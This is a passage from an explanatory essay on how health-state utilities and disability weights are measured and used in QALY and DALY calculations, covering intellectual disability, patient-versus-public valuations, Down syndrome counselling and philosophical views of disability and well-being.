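The time trade-off can add healthy years at the start. If someone finds 7 years of full health as good as 10 years of full health followed by 10 years in the state, then 7 = 10 + 10u, where u is the utility of the state, so u = −0.3. The lowest possible utility is −1, for a person who would give up all 10 healthy years to avoid the 10 years in the state. With 20 healthy years at the start, it would be −2, so the lowest possible utility depends on how the question is designed.

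A negative utility means that extra time in the state counts as a loss, so five more years at −0.3 subtract 1.5 QALYs. The utility is based on how people rank a state that most of them have only imagined, so it does not show that those who live in it would prefer to be dead.

### Questionnaires scored by the public

Interviews of this kind are slow and difficult, so many studies use a questionnaire instead. The best known is the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current adult version has five levels of severity for each, which makes 3,125 possible combinations. Researchers ask a sample of the public to value some of these, usually with a form of the time trade-off, then fit a formula that predicts the rest to produce a full list of values, called a value set.

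Suppose a value set subtracts 0.20 for severe problems with walking and 0.05 for slight pain. A patient who reports only these two problems gets a utility of 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. She has described her own health, but other people's answers determine how much each problem lowers her utility. Many health agencies recommend this arrangement, and others dispute it.

The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. The EQ-5D has no questions about memory or understanding, so an intellectual disability lowers the score only through its effects on things like washing, dressing or work. Turner and colleagues note that general questionnaires can be insensitive to dementia and that most were designed for Western countries. The newer AP-7D is based on interviews in nine East and Southeast Asian countries and includes questions about relations with other people and being a burden to others.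 Two people with the same impairment could score differently on it because one person's family copes more easily.

### From utilities to QALYs

A QALY calculation multiplies the time spent in each health state by that state's utility and adds the results. If a patient would live 10 years at a utility of 0.6 without treatment and 12 years at 0.8 with it, the treatment gains 9.6 − 6 = 3.6 QALYs.

Full health, which has a utility of 1, is better than the health most people have. Turner and colleagues cite an English study that put life expectancy at 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women, and quality-adjusted life expectancy at 68.21 years for men and 68.24 for women. Dividing quality-adjusted life expectancy by life expectancy gives an average utility of about 0.86 for men and 0.82 for women. A man whose impairment gives him a utility of 0.7 is therefore 0.3 below full health but only about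 0.16 below the average Englishman. An analyst comparing a disabled life with a typical one needs the smaller figure.

Multiplying utility by time looks like plain bookkeeping, but it makes strong assumptions about what people prefer. Joseph Pliskin and colleagues showed that QALYs represent a person's preferences if she maximises expected utility and also meets three conditions:

- Mutual utility independence: how she ranks gambles over states of health does not depend on how long she will live, and how she ranks gambles over length of life does not depend on her state of health.
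- Constant proportional trade-off: she would give up the same fraction of her remaining life for a given improvement, however long that life is. Someone who would give up 2 years out of 10 would also give up 8 out of 40.
- Risk neutrality over life years: in a given state of health, she is indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none.

Risk neutrality is the easiest to test. Turner and colleagues report that studies of gambles over survival consistently find departures from it. The effect on measured utilities can be large. Suppose a cautious person values t years in a state at h × √t, where h is 1 for full health and 0.9 for life with paralysed legs. She satisfies the other two conditions, but √t makes her prefer a certain year to a gamble with the same average. If she expects to live 10 years, her standard gamble is

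0.9 × √10 = p × √10

so p is 0.9. In the time trade-off she looks for the number of healthy years x at which

√x = 0.9 × √10

This gives x = 8.1 and a utility of 0.81. The other method gives 0.90, even though she has been consistent. An operation with a 15% risk of death would be worth having at a utility of 0.81 but not at 0.90.

One proposed explanation for the persistent gap between standard gamble and time trade-off values is that people are not risk neutral. In this example, the standard gamble gives the correct h and the time trade-off value is too low. If the person instead follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule, the standard gamble value is too high because of her caution about death. Her two answers alone are not enough to determine which correction to make.

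Constant proportional trade-off fails when people expect to die soon. In 1981 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked healthy volunteers how much survival they would give up to keep their voices if they had cancer of the larynx. Many would shorten a long life, but hardly anyone would give up any time when the expected survival was five years or less. A time trade-off over a short survival can therefore suggest that a disability does no harm to people who would give up years of a full lifetime to avoid it.

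Utility independence can fail for severe states. In 1982 Heather Sutherland and colleagues described a "maximal endurable time", beyond which some people no longer wanted to live in a bad state that they had considered worth living in for a shorter period. No single utility can represent that preference, because time in the state adds value at first and later subtracts it. The problem is especially serious for permanent disabilities, since researchers often ask about 10 years in a state and analysts then apply the answer to a whole life.

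A health service can reply that it wants to maximise health and never meant QALYs to represent each patient's preferences. Economists call this view extra-welfarism. It makes the failed tests less damaging, but Pliskin's argument for multiplying utility by time is then no longer available, and the multiplication needs another justification. Other economists have changed the formula. The Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness framework, for example, does not assume risk neutrality and includes the ordinary QALY as a special case.

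### Comparing other people

The standard gamble and the time trade-off ask what someone would choose for herself. The person trade-off asks how she would divide help between others. One version offers a choice between extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year and doing the same for N people with a disability. When she finds the two equally good,

u = 1,000 ÷ N

In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people with a disability (N) would have to be kept alive for the outcome to be as good as keeping 1,000 healthy people alive. The utility u is 1,000/N and the disability weight is 1 − u, so an answer of 2,000 makes both 0.5. Someone who thinks that everyone has an equal claim to be kept alive will answer 1,000, which gives every disability a utility of 1, even if she very much wants to avoid being disabled herself. The answer therefore mixes a judgement about the condition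 with a judgement about fairness.

A paired comparison asks for much less. The respondent reads short descriptions of two people and says which is healthier. Each answer gives only an order, and the size of the difference comes from how far respondents agree. If they split evenly, the two states are about equally severe. If nearly everyone picks the same person, the states are far apart. The usual statistical model, a probit regression, can be written as

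P(A is judged healthier than B) = Φ(severity of B − severity of A)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An even split means a difference of 0, an 84% majority a difference of about 1, and a 98% majority a difference of about 2.

These units have no connection with death, so researchers need another question to fix the ends of the scale. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) describes a question that asks respondents to compare two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong condition that is not fatal. Respondents say which programme did more for the health of the population. If preventing 5,000 cases of the condition counts as much as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition's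 disability weight is 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

When Haagsma and colleagues put this question to samples of the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, the number of cases prevented and the severity of the condition had little effect on the answers. Raising the number of cases a programme prevented from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the probability that respondents chose it by only 0.12 among the least educated and 0.19 among the most educated. The paired comparisons worked better. Respondents who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time, and results from the four countries agreed closely.

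### The Global Burden of Disease weights

The most widely used disability weights come from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates how much healthy life each disease and injury costs the world's population. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington coordinates it. The study counts losses in DALYs, which have two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

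Years lived with disability are the time spent in a state multiplied by its disability weight. Suppose someone lives for 60 years with a condition whose weight is 0.160 and then dies of it, at an age when remaining life expectancy in the reference table is 30 years. The loss is 30 + 60 × 0.160 = 39.6 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The reference table uses the longest remaining life expectancy recorded at each age in any country, so that a death in a poor country counts for no less than one in a rich country.

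*Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* (Bellinger, 2018) compares the weights that successive rounds of the Global Burden of Disease study gave to intellectual disability. The last column applies these weights to 60 years of life.

| Intellectual disability | GBD 2004 | GBD 2010 | GBD 2015 | Healthy years lost over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.290 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 17, then 2, then 3 |
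| Moderate | 0.430 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 26, then 5, then 6 |
| Severe | 0.820 | 0.126 | 0.160 | 49, then 8, then 10 |
| Profound | 0.760 | 0.157 | 0.200 | 46, then 9, then 12 |

Under the disability weights used in 2004, a 60-year life with severe intellectual disability counted as a loss of about 49 years of healthy life. By 2010 that figure had fallen to about 8 years. The 2004 weights also treated severe intellectual disability as worse than profound intellectual disability, although people with profound disability need more help.

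The years in the table are simple products. Before 2010, the study also discounted future years and gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age. At a discount rate of 3%, 60 years count as about 28, and the 49 lost years as about 23. GBD 2010 dropped both adjustments, although many economic evaluations still discount future years.

Most of the 2004 weights came from the study's 1996 revision. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* describes how ten health experts valued 483 health states for that revision, on a scale largely determined by the person trade-off. Read as an answer to a person trade-off question, a weight of 0.820 means that extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people is as good as doing the same for about 5,600 people with severe intellectual disability.

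GBD 2010 replaced the experts with about 30,000 members of the public. Some took part in household or telephone surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and the rest answered an open internet survey. Paired comparison replaced the person trade-off as the main method. In the original study, according to Turner and colleagues, the burden of disease meant a loss of well-being. Since 2010 the weights have been meant to measure only a loss of health, so the survey asked who was healthier, not who was better off.

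Because all of this changed at once, the figures do not show how much each change contributed, but the pattern across conditions gives some indication. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* (Chatterjee and Gosselin, 2015) lists a weight of 0.600 for blindness from cataract in the 1990 study and 0.195 for blindness in 2010, while the weight for severe diarrhoea rose from 0.119 to 0.281. This is roughly what one would expect from a question about health, since a blind person may be in excellent health and a person with severe diarrhoea is plainly ill. Chatterjee and Gosselin suspect that the public also paid too much attention to acute pain and too little to lasting impairment.

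Their own study shows how much the choice can matter. They calculated the benefit of a year's surgery at one hospital, using the same patients and the same assumptions about treatment each time. The operations averted 11,517 DALYs with the 1990 weights and 9,401 with the 2010 weights. Individual operations changed far more. The benefit of cataract surgery fell from 2,599 DALYs to 156, and that of elective Caesarean sections rose from 593 to 2,957. (Part of the fall for cataracts comes from matching them to moderate visual impairment in the 2010 list instead of blindness.)

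### How the wording changes the weights

Each respondent sees only a few dozen words about a condition, so the weight depends on what those words mention. Kristin Voigt and Nicholas King, in *Disability weights in the global burden of disease 2010 study* (2014), were among the critics of the 2010 descriptions. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) summarises these critics' complaint that the descriptions could favour some conditions over others or treat different levels of the same condition inconsistently.

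Salomon and colleagues then rewrote 30 descriptions and tested them. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss had left out its effects on communication and relations with other people. When the new description included them, the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Over 60 years, that raises the calculated loss from 2 healthy years to 13. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296.

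The published margins of error did not account for this. The 95% interval for complete hearing loss was 0.020 to 0.052 before the change and 0.144 to 0.307 after it. These intervals reflect variation in the answers to a description, but not the possibility that the description is poor. The same caution applies to the interval for severe intellectual disability, 0.107 to 0.226.

Rewriting the descriptions of intellectual disability had a smaller effect, and the GBD 2013 survey produced the weights that Bellinger lists for 2015. These descriptions also show how hard it is to ask about health alone. The one for mild intellectual disability mentions slow learning at school, needing help to raise children and being able to do only simple supervised jobs. Whether someone finds a job depends partly on employers, as supporters of the social model would point out. If a description includes such effects,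 the resulting weight measures more than health, but leaving them out, as the first description of deafness did, may miss most of what the disability involves.

Another weakness is how the weights are fixed to the scale. Salomon and colleagues used answers about health programmes from the 2010 internet survey because the European answers were so unreliable. The internet respondents had chosen to take part, and 93% of them had higher education. Although the paired comparisons come from a broad sample of the public, each state's distance from death depends on a small number of answers from this much narrower group. The question they answered also resembles the person trade-off that the new method was supposed to replace.

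### Whether the new weights are too low

Bellinger, who studies the effects of lead and other poisons on children's brains, argues that the new weights greatly understate the harm. Borderline intellectual functioning has a weight of 0.011, the same as the loss of a thumb. Profound intellectual disability, in which a person has almost no language and needs help with every activity, has a weight of 0.200, below the 0.279 for a recently broken pelvis. The fracture adds far fewer DALYs in total because it heals, but while it lasts it counts as the greater loss of health.

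Bellinger suggests that the public may see someone with an intellectual disability as disabled but healthy, because she has no disease. Health professionals may have been thinking of her whole future, including education, work and social life. He prefers this broader view and notes that the World Health Organization's constitution defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. He worries that governments will give too little priority to preventing lead poisoning if they rely on the current weights.

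The examples are persuasive if the weights are meant to show how much a condition affects a person's life. They are weaker as evidence that the survey measured health badly, since an adult with a profound intellectual disability may be physically well for decades. Defenders of the narrow definition can accept everything Bellinger says about lost opportunities and reply that a government should count those losses separately. That reply works only if someone does count them. When officials rank health programmes by DALYs alone, whatever the weights leave out has no effect on the ranking.

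Returning to the 2004 weights would create a different problem, because a weight of 0.820 combines the condition with its social consequences and the experts' views about whose lives to extend, and nobody can separate these afterwards. The same weight also applies in every country, although losses in education and work vary with the support available. Respondents in very different countries largely agreed about who was healthier, but critics cited by Turner and colleagues argue that they might not agree about whose life was going better.

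Some economists would measure well-being directly, using a proposed unit called the well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which is based on people's own reports of how their lives are going. Others would measure capabilities, meaning what a person is free to do and be. Either approach would cover more of what Bellinger wants to include, but a low score would not show how much of the loss came from the impairment and how much from poverty or exclusion.

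### The weights now in use

The 2013 surveys still supply the weights for intellectual disability, as far as published results show. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* covers 440 health states, including combinations of conditions. The figures for autism make it possible to check the weights for intellectual disability. Santomauro, Erskine and colleagues (2025), in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, give a weight of 0.169 for autism without intellectual disability and 0.302 for autism with severe intellectual disability. The study combines two conditions by multiplying the health that each leaves:

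1 − (1 − 0.169) × (1 − 0.160) = 0.302

The result matches only if severe intellectual disability still has a weight of about 0.160. The same calculation with 0.200 for profound disability gives 0.335, close to the published 0.336. The GBD 2023 weights are based on the same surveys, according to *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026).

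Some countries have their own disability weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* reports values for 210 health states, several of them higher than the global ones. A severe acute infection has a weight of 0.213 in the Dutch set, compared with 0.133 in GBD 2013. Turner and colleagues found that some cost-effectiveness studies still use outdated GBD weights, or weights that the GBD study never adopted.

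Subtracting a disability weight from 1 does not give a reliable health-state utility. For severe intellectual disability it would give 0.84, but the people surveyed to produce the weight judged who was healthier, not what risk of death they would accept or how many years of life they would give up to avoid the condition. Turner and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which health states with higher EQ-5D utilities had lower GBD weights, but the relationship was not linear. An analyst who uses 0.84 in a QALY calculation should therefore state that it was converted from a disability weight and check whether the conclusion holds with other values.

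## Whose judgement of the disabled life to use

Scoring patients' EQ-5D answers with the public's values matters because, in most comparisons, people who live with a condition rate it higher than people who only imagine it. The gap varies widely and sometimes disappears or reverses.

### How large the gap is

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outsiders regard such lives as undesirable. Whether or not they were content, the people interviewed linked their quality of life to a balance of body, mind and spirit and to good relations with those around them. Nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not report a good quality of life, so the result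 does not show that serious disability makes no difference.

The Independent Living Institute, a disability organisation, lists older studies of people with spinal cord injuries. In one, three-quarters rated their quality of life as good or excellent. In another, patients in rehabilitation reported about as much depression as the general population, but hospital staff in regular contact with them consistently overestimated how depressed they were.

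These studies asked people how their lives were going, but comparing utilities requires asking patients and non-patients the same kind of valuation question. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies that did this and found that patients valued health states more highly. The difference between the two averages was a fifth of the typical spread of answers (Cohen's d = 0.20). If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of patients rate a state above the average for non-patients.

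The gap between patients' and non-patients' values depended on the method used and on what the patients were rating. Patients' values were on average 0.05 higher in time trade-offs and 0.04 higher on visual analogue scales. Standard gambles showed no significant difference, perhaps because caution about death pushes everyone's answers towards 1. The effect size was 0.14 when patients valued a written description, as the non-patients did, and 0.67 when they valued their own health. In the three time trade-off comparisons where patients valued their own health, the difference was 0.24, or 2.4 QALYs over ten years. Three comparisons are too few to establish the size of the gap, but they suggest that it has more to do with rating one's own life than with being a patient.

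An earlier meta-analysis by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 33 articles and found average differences of about 0.01 or less between patients and the general population, even when patients rated their own health. Peeters suggests that newer studies may explain part of the disagreement, and that the earlier analysis may have gone wrong by including several results from the same respondents.

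In two studies, the gap between patients' and the public's ratings tended to be wider for worse health states. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, compared 2,099 injured New Zealanders with 396 members of the public. On a scale from 0 to 100, injured people with moderate problems in all five areas of the EQ-5D rated their health at 55, and the public rated the same description at 42. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports that patients valued the severe form of this chronic bowel disease at 0.73 and the public at 0.65, but the two groups agreed within 0.01 about the mild form. Some of the gap for the severe form comes from the 30% of patients and 10% of the public who would not give up any length of life for better health, and whose answers therefore count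 as 1.

*Do chronic disease patients value generic health states differently* (Gandhi, Thumboo and colleagues, 2015) compared how people in Singapore with and without chronic diseases rated the same written descriptions of health states. Of five patient groups, only the 44 people with heart disease differed meaningfully from healthy respondents, by 4.6 points out of 100. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* reports the usual gap, with survivors giving higher values than the public, but cites a time trade-off study in which the public gave higher values than patients with breast or colorectal cancer. Because the gap varies in size and direction, an analyst cannot correct the public's values by adding a fixed amount.

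### Testing the explanations

One proposed cause is that healthy people focus on what a condition would take away and forget the parts of life it would not affect. Peeters asked patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and members of the public imagining they had it, to name what had mattered to them in the past week. The public mostly named things that arthritis would make worse, while the patients named good and bad things, including many unconnected with the disease. This supports the explanation, but exercises designed to widen people's attention have failed to remove the effect. Longer descriptions of the condition also made little difference.

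Another possibility is that patients adapt and the public does not foresee it. Peeters also followed people with recent spinal cord injuries, who valued their own health at three points in time. Their time trade-off values changed by more than their growing independence could explain, and the change was partly related to how well they felt they had adjusted. Their visual analogue ratings showed no such change. Damschroder and colleagues gave members of the public an exercise about adaptation before they rated health states. The exercise raised their answers on a visual analogue scale and in a person trade-off, but it had no effect in a follow-up with the time trade-off and the standard gamble.

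Adaptation also has limits. Lucas used two long-running national surveys, from Germany and the United Kingdom, to follow people who became seriously disabled. Seven years later, their satisfaction with life was still as low as in the first year. But outsiders can overestimate a loss even when the person doesn't adapt to it. Suppose someone's satisfaction falls from 8 to 6 out of 10 and stays there, while outsiders guess that it would fall to 4. Newly disabled people, by contrast, can be too optimistic about their own future. When Peeters followed patients after an amputation or a colostomy (an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen), they expected much more improvement than they later reported.

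Patients might also come to use the scale differently. Someone who has met people in far worse health may now give 80 to the same condition she would once have given 60. The study of spinal cord injuries tested for this by having patients value the same imaginary state each time. If their use of the scale had shifted, those values should have moved too, but they did not. The New Zealand results also count against the idea that injured people generally give generous scores. Injured people who reported no problems on the EQ-5D rated their health at 85, while the public put that state at 97. The injured people may have had ailments that the questionnaire did not cover.

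A less welcome explanation is that people come to expect less. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 papers on whose values to use, and drew on Menzel's list of kinds of adaptation. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up a wheelchair sport, grow more skilled at what she can still do, or come to care about other things. She may also settle for less, deny how limited she is, or forget what full health was like. We cannot tell from a utility of 0.8 which of these produced it. The arthritis patients readily named the bad parts of their lives, which is some evidence against denial but not against lowered expectations, since a person can see her losses clearly and have stopped hoping for anything better. Such surveys cannot settle whether contentment of that kind shows that a life goes well.

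Finally, the people who answer may not be typical. Surveys of patients miss those who have died and often those who are too ill to take part, which makes a condition look milder. Lucas's data are less open to this objection because they come from interviews with the same people before and after they became disabled. Samples of the public are selective as well. In New Zealand 1,360 people returned the questionnaire, but the analysis excluded 964 of them, mostly because their answers were incomplete or inconsistent.

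Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* reports that long-term Australian data did not support the disability paradox, because people with milder disabilities and better social and economic conditions had a better quality of life. This is a fair objection to the view that severity is irrelevant, but it does not refute Albrecht and Devlieger, because many people in a group can have good lives even if the group does worse on average.

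### Disability from birth

Most of this evidence comes from adults who became ill or injured. Someone born with an impairment has not lost an ability, so "adaptation" describes her poorly. According to *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* (Bray, Spencer and Edwards, 2020), people with congenital disabilities report more satisfaction with life than people who acquired a disability later, and have a stronger sense of identity and more confidence in dealing with the disability. People born with a mobility impairment do not necessarily think that it greatly affects their quality of life if they have a suitable wheelchair or other aid.

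Using the public's values can produce a very different result. On the older, three-level EQ-5D, the worst answer about mobility is "confined to bed". Some wheelchair users choose it because no answer describes them. In the UK value set for this version, that answer alone lowers utility from 1 to 0.336 for a person who has no other problem. Ten years of her life then count as 3.36 QALYs, even if she travels to work every day in a powered wheelchair. The five-level version offers more answers, but its mobility question is still about walking.

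Bray, Spencer and Edwards reviewed 31 studies of utility measures in people with congenital mobility impairments. Utilities fell with the severity of cerebral palsy or spina bifida, so the measures do reflect real differences in health. But they agreed only weakly with many measures designed for specific conditions. Nearly all the studies concerned cerebral palsy, spina bifida or childhood hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), and few covered genetic conditions such as muscular dystrophy.

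In decisions before birth, a woman who imagines her future child with a condition may picture losing her own abilities, but the child would never go through that loss. Utilities from people injured as adults would be a poor substitute, because many of them did go through it.

### Down syndrome and what parents are told

People with the same genetic condition can disagree about how much it matters. In *On Objectivity in Prenatal Genetic Care*, Paul and Löwy (2018) describe the views of people with hypohidrotic ectodermal dysplasia, an inherited condition that affects the face, the teeth and the ability to sweat, and can cause dangerous fevers. Some want to spare their children what they went through. Others think sharing the condition would bring the family closer, and regard a relative's decision to select against it as a judgement on their own lives.

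The dispute is sharpest over Down syndrome. Many parents, disability-rights campaigners and opponents of abortion say that doctors give pregnant women too bleak a picture of the condition, and that people with Down syndrome and their families are almost always satisfied with their lives. The most often cited evidence comes from American studies by Brian Skotko and colleagues, who asked people with Down syndrome, their parents and their siblings how they saw their lives.

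Paul and Löwy accept that such studies are useful but note that they typically recruit through Down syndrome organisations, and that Skotko and other researchers acknowledge the resulting bias. Families who join an organisation may be coping better than those who do not, and contented members may be more likely to reply. Suppose an organisation writes to 1,000 families, 300 reply, and 285 of those say they are satisfied. That is 95% of the replies, but anywhere from 285 to 985 of the 1,000 families could be satisfied. Surveys answered by people with Down syndrome themselves also leave out those who cannot speak or follow the questions.

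Studies that sample a whole population avoid some of these problems, but few exist, and most concern children and adolescents. One from Italy found that few adults with Down syndrome had a job or any other regular activity. After age 30, many more people lost abilities, just as support for them declined. These findings concern activities and support, so they do not contradict reports of satisfaction. But they show that a description of happy children leaves out much of a life that now averages about 60 years in some countries.

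Paul and Löwy are less cautious with one of their own figures. They report that 76% of the mothers in a Brazilian association for children with congenital Zika syndrome had been abandoned by their partners, as evidence that a child's disability can break up a family. That figure also comes from the members of one organisation, and mothers left on their own may have had more reason to join. Moreover, the syndrome results from an infection in pregnancy and is not genetic.

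Parents, however, often hear a one-sidedly positive account. In the video *Dear Future Mom*, which had nearly eight million views by 2018, 15 people with Down syndrome tell a pregnant woman that her child will be able to speak, read, work and live alone. The video does not mention heart defects, early Alzheimer's disease, the possibility that the child will never speak, or who will provide care once the parents cannot. Professional guidance can mislead more subtly. Guidelines from the American genetic counsellors' society state that people with Down syndrome can be employed, but not how many are.

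Paul and Löwy recommend giving parents examples of mild and severe cases, with the frequency of each. They also recommend telling parents that families who live with a condition generally rate their lives higher than people who imagine it do, and that adapting can be slow and painful and does not happen in every family. This information would improve the probabilities in a parent's calculation as well as the utilities, because "Down syndrome" covers many possible lives. But the surveys do not supply the utilities, because a mother who says that her son is happy has not said what risk or loss of time would be worth accepting to avoid his condition.

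### When somebody else has to answer

Babies cannot rate their lives, and neither can many people with profound intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia. A proxy, usually a parent, partner or nurse, has to answer for them. The two standard questionnaires for children, the EQ-5D-Y and the Health Utilities Index, are validated for children's own answers only from age eight, so all ratings of younger children come from adults.

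A proxy can estimate what the person would say about her life if she could speak, or judge how good that life seems to the proxy. A father might believe that his daughter enjoys her days and still rate her life low because of everything she will never do. His exhaustion may also affect the rating. A calculation should count the effects of care on parents as part of the parents' well-being. If those effects also lower the utility assigned to the child's life, the calculation counts them twice.

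Researchers can compare proxies' answers with patients' when both are able to respond. Peeters found that partners of people with rheumatoid arthritis gave values between those of the patients and those of the public, which suggests that living with a patient corrects part of an outsider's error. For *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* (2017), Bray, Noyes and colleagues interviewed 11 children and 24 parents. The two groups broadly agreed, and both tended to define a good life by taking part in things, feeling worthwhile and being healthy.

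That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven of the children spoke in the same interview as a parent, and the other four, all over 16, took part without one. Another 17 parents answered alone, 12 because the child was under five and 5 because they felt an interview would not suit the child. Only about 22% of the families invited took part. Agreement between parents and teenagers who can talk is little evidence about the ratings of parents whose children will never talk. Nobody can check a proxy's rating against those children's own, so an analyst should try a wide range of utilities.

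### Choosing between the public and patients

An analyst can use the values of the public, of patients, of parents or other proxies, or of members of the public who have learned what patients report. Health agencies differ mainly over the first two. In 1996 an American expert panel recommended using the public's values to allocate resources. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, takes the same view. On 27 August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt new values for the five-level EQ-5D, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. The new values are based on the preferences of 1,200 people in the UK (NICE, 2025) and replace values from the 1990s.

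Sweden's agency for subsidising medicines, TLV, has preferred the opposite. In its general advice, TLV (2017) favoured weights from people in the health state over those from people who had only read a description of it. The agency has since replaced its rules with TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, so the 2017 wording is no longer a safe guide to current practice. In Germany, decision-makers do not accept values from the general public, according to Ludwig, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*

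Ludwig and colleagues also found that patients in Germany and Spain gave more weight than the public to mobility, self-care and usual activities, and less to pain and anxiety. Whether patients' or the public's values are used can therefore change which treatments rank highest, as well as how serious each condition appears.

The usual argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund health care and any of them may need it one day. Helgesson and colleagues reply that this concerns who should decide how to spend money, not who knows what a condition is like. Taxpayers could set priorities using patients' values, just as they can vote on flood defences using engineers' estimates. The surveys ask members of the public to think about their own health, as OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains, rather than about priorities.

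A better argument is that patients may exaggerate how bad their health is to get treatment. Helgesson and colleagues answer that patients usually rate their health higher than the public does, which weakens the case for treating them. They conclude that patients' values are more accurate, mainly because patients are better informed, but accept that patients can also misjudge their situation.

Educating the public first might combine the advantages of public and patient values, but the failed attempts to widen people's attention and the mixed results of the adaptation exercise suggest that information alone will not be enough. Another approach, which Bray and colleagues attribute to Versteegh and Brouwer, is to calculate the result with both sets of values where possible. If a treatment is worth its cost under both, nobody needs to choose between them. For a decision about a particular child,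 the case for using patients' values is stronger, because the question is what that child's life would be like and taxpayers' priorities are not involved.

### Why a higher rating makes a cure look less valuable

Suppose the public assigns a condition a utility of 0.6 and the people who have it assign it 0.8. The table shows the QALYs gained over ten years from three treatments.

| Treatment | Public's utility (0.6) | Patients' utility (0.8) |
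|---|---|---|
| Curing the condition | 4 | 2 |
| Saving the patient's life without curing the condition | 6 | 8 |
| Saving her life and curing the condition | 10 | 10 |

Using patients' values instead of the public's makes it more worthwhile to save patients' lives and less worthwhile to cure them. A £40,000 cure costs £10,000 per QALY on the public's values and £20,000 on the patients'. Using whichever value favours the patient each time gives an impossible total. Saving her life would gain 8 QALYs and curing her another 4, making 12 in ten years, when the maximum is 10.

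Wilson and colleagues calculated the effect on a real decision about whether to pay for keyhole surgery for colon cancer. Its advantage over open surgery is a quicker recovery, so its value depends on how bad the weeks of recovery are. An earlier analysis had used the New Zealand public's utility of 0.464 for that period. Raising it to 0.594, to reflect the injured people's ratings, increased the cost per QALY from $70,389 to $94,661 in one trial and from $25,857 to $34,422 in another. Increases of this size could lead a health service to refuse to pay for the surgery.

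Drug companies also have a stake in the choice, because a drug that improves quality of life looks better value if the untreated condition has a low utility. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* (Pan, Skroumpelos and colleagues, 2026) lists the disability paradox among the difficulties of asking patients for utilities. Most of its authors work for a pharmaceutical company, but the concern may still be sound. Patients who have worked hard to live well with a condition raise its utility and so weaken the case for treating it, which seems unfair to them.

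Helgesson and colleagues regard all such consequences as irrelevant to which values are accurate. On that view, a health service that thinks a cure deserves more money should openly pay more per QALY for it or openly count benefits other than health. Lowering the utility of living with the condition would hide that decision, and would also count against the same patients whenever they needed treatment to stay alive.

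## Whether a disability makes a life go worse

A survey can show that a deaf woman is content, but not whether her life is going as well as it would if she could hear. The answer depends on what well-being is and on how her life compares with one she has not led. Philosophers disagree about both, but an expected-utility calculation requires a number for the difference between the two lives.

### The mere-difference view

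The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes holds that being disabled, like being gay or male, makes a person different but not, by itself, worse off. According to a review of her 2016 book *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she regards disability as a way of having a minority body. She defends this view for physical disabilities and takes no position on cognitive ones.

Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, objects that critics attack a more extreme view than hers. She accepts that disability tends to make lives worse in present conditions, through poverty, unemployment and isolation. She also accepts that some disadvantages would remain in a just society, where her own limited mobility would still make running and lifting harder. She denies only that such limits systematically lower a person's overall well-being. Michael Phelps has more physical ability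 than the rest of us, and Scrooge has more opportunities than Bob Cratchit, but we don't assume that this gives either man a better life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) distinguishes several claims people make when they call disability neutral. One is that a disability has no direct effect on well-being, apart from whatever it leads to. Few philosophers would dispute this, because hardly anything except pain is plausibly bad in that direct way. A much stronger claim is that a disabled person is typically exactly as well off as she would have been without the disability. Few if any philosophers defend this claim, even for a society without discrimination.

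The calculation depends on how well off the person would be with and without the disability in the world she will live in. Parents could agree with Barnes and still assign a lower utility to life with a disability because they expect schools and employers to treat their child badly. Her utility in a society without discrimination would separate the effects of the disability from the effects of how others treat her, but nobody can measure it. Such a society could take many forms, she might do better in some than in others, and we know little about how she would do in any of them.

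### Fewer options and fewer spares

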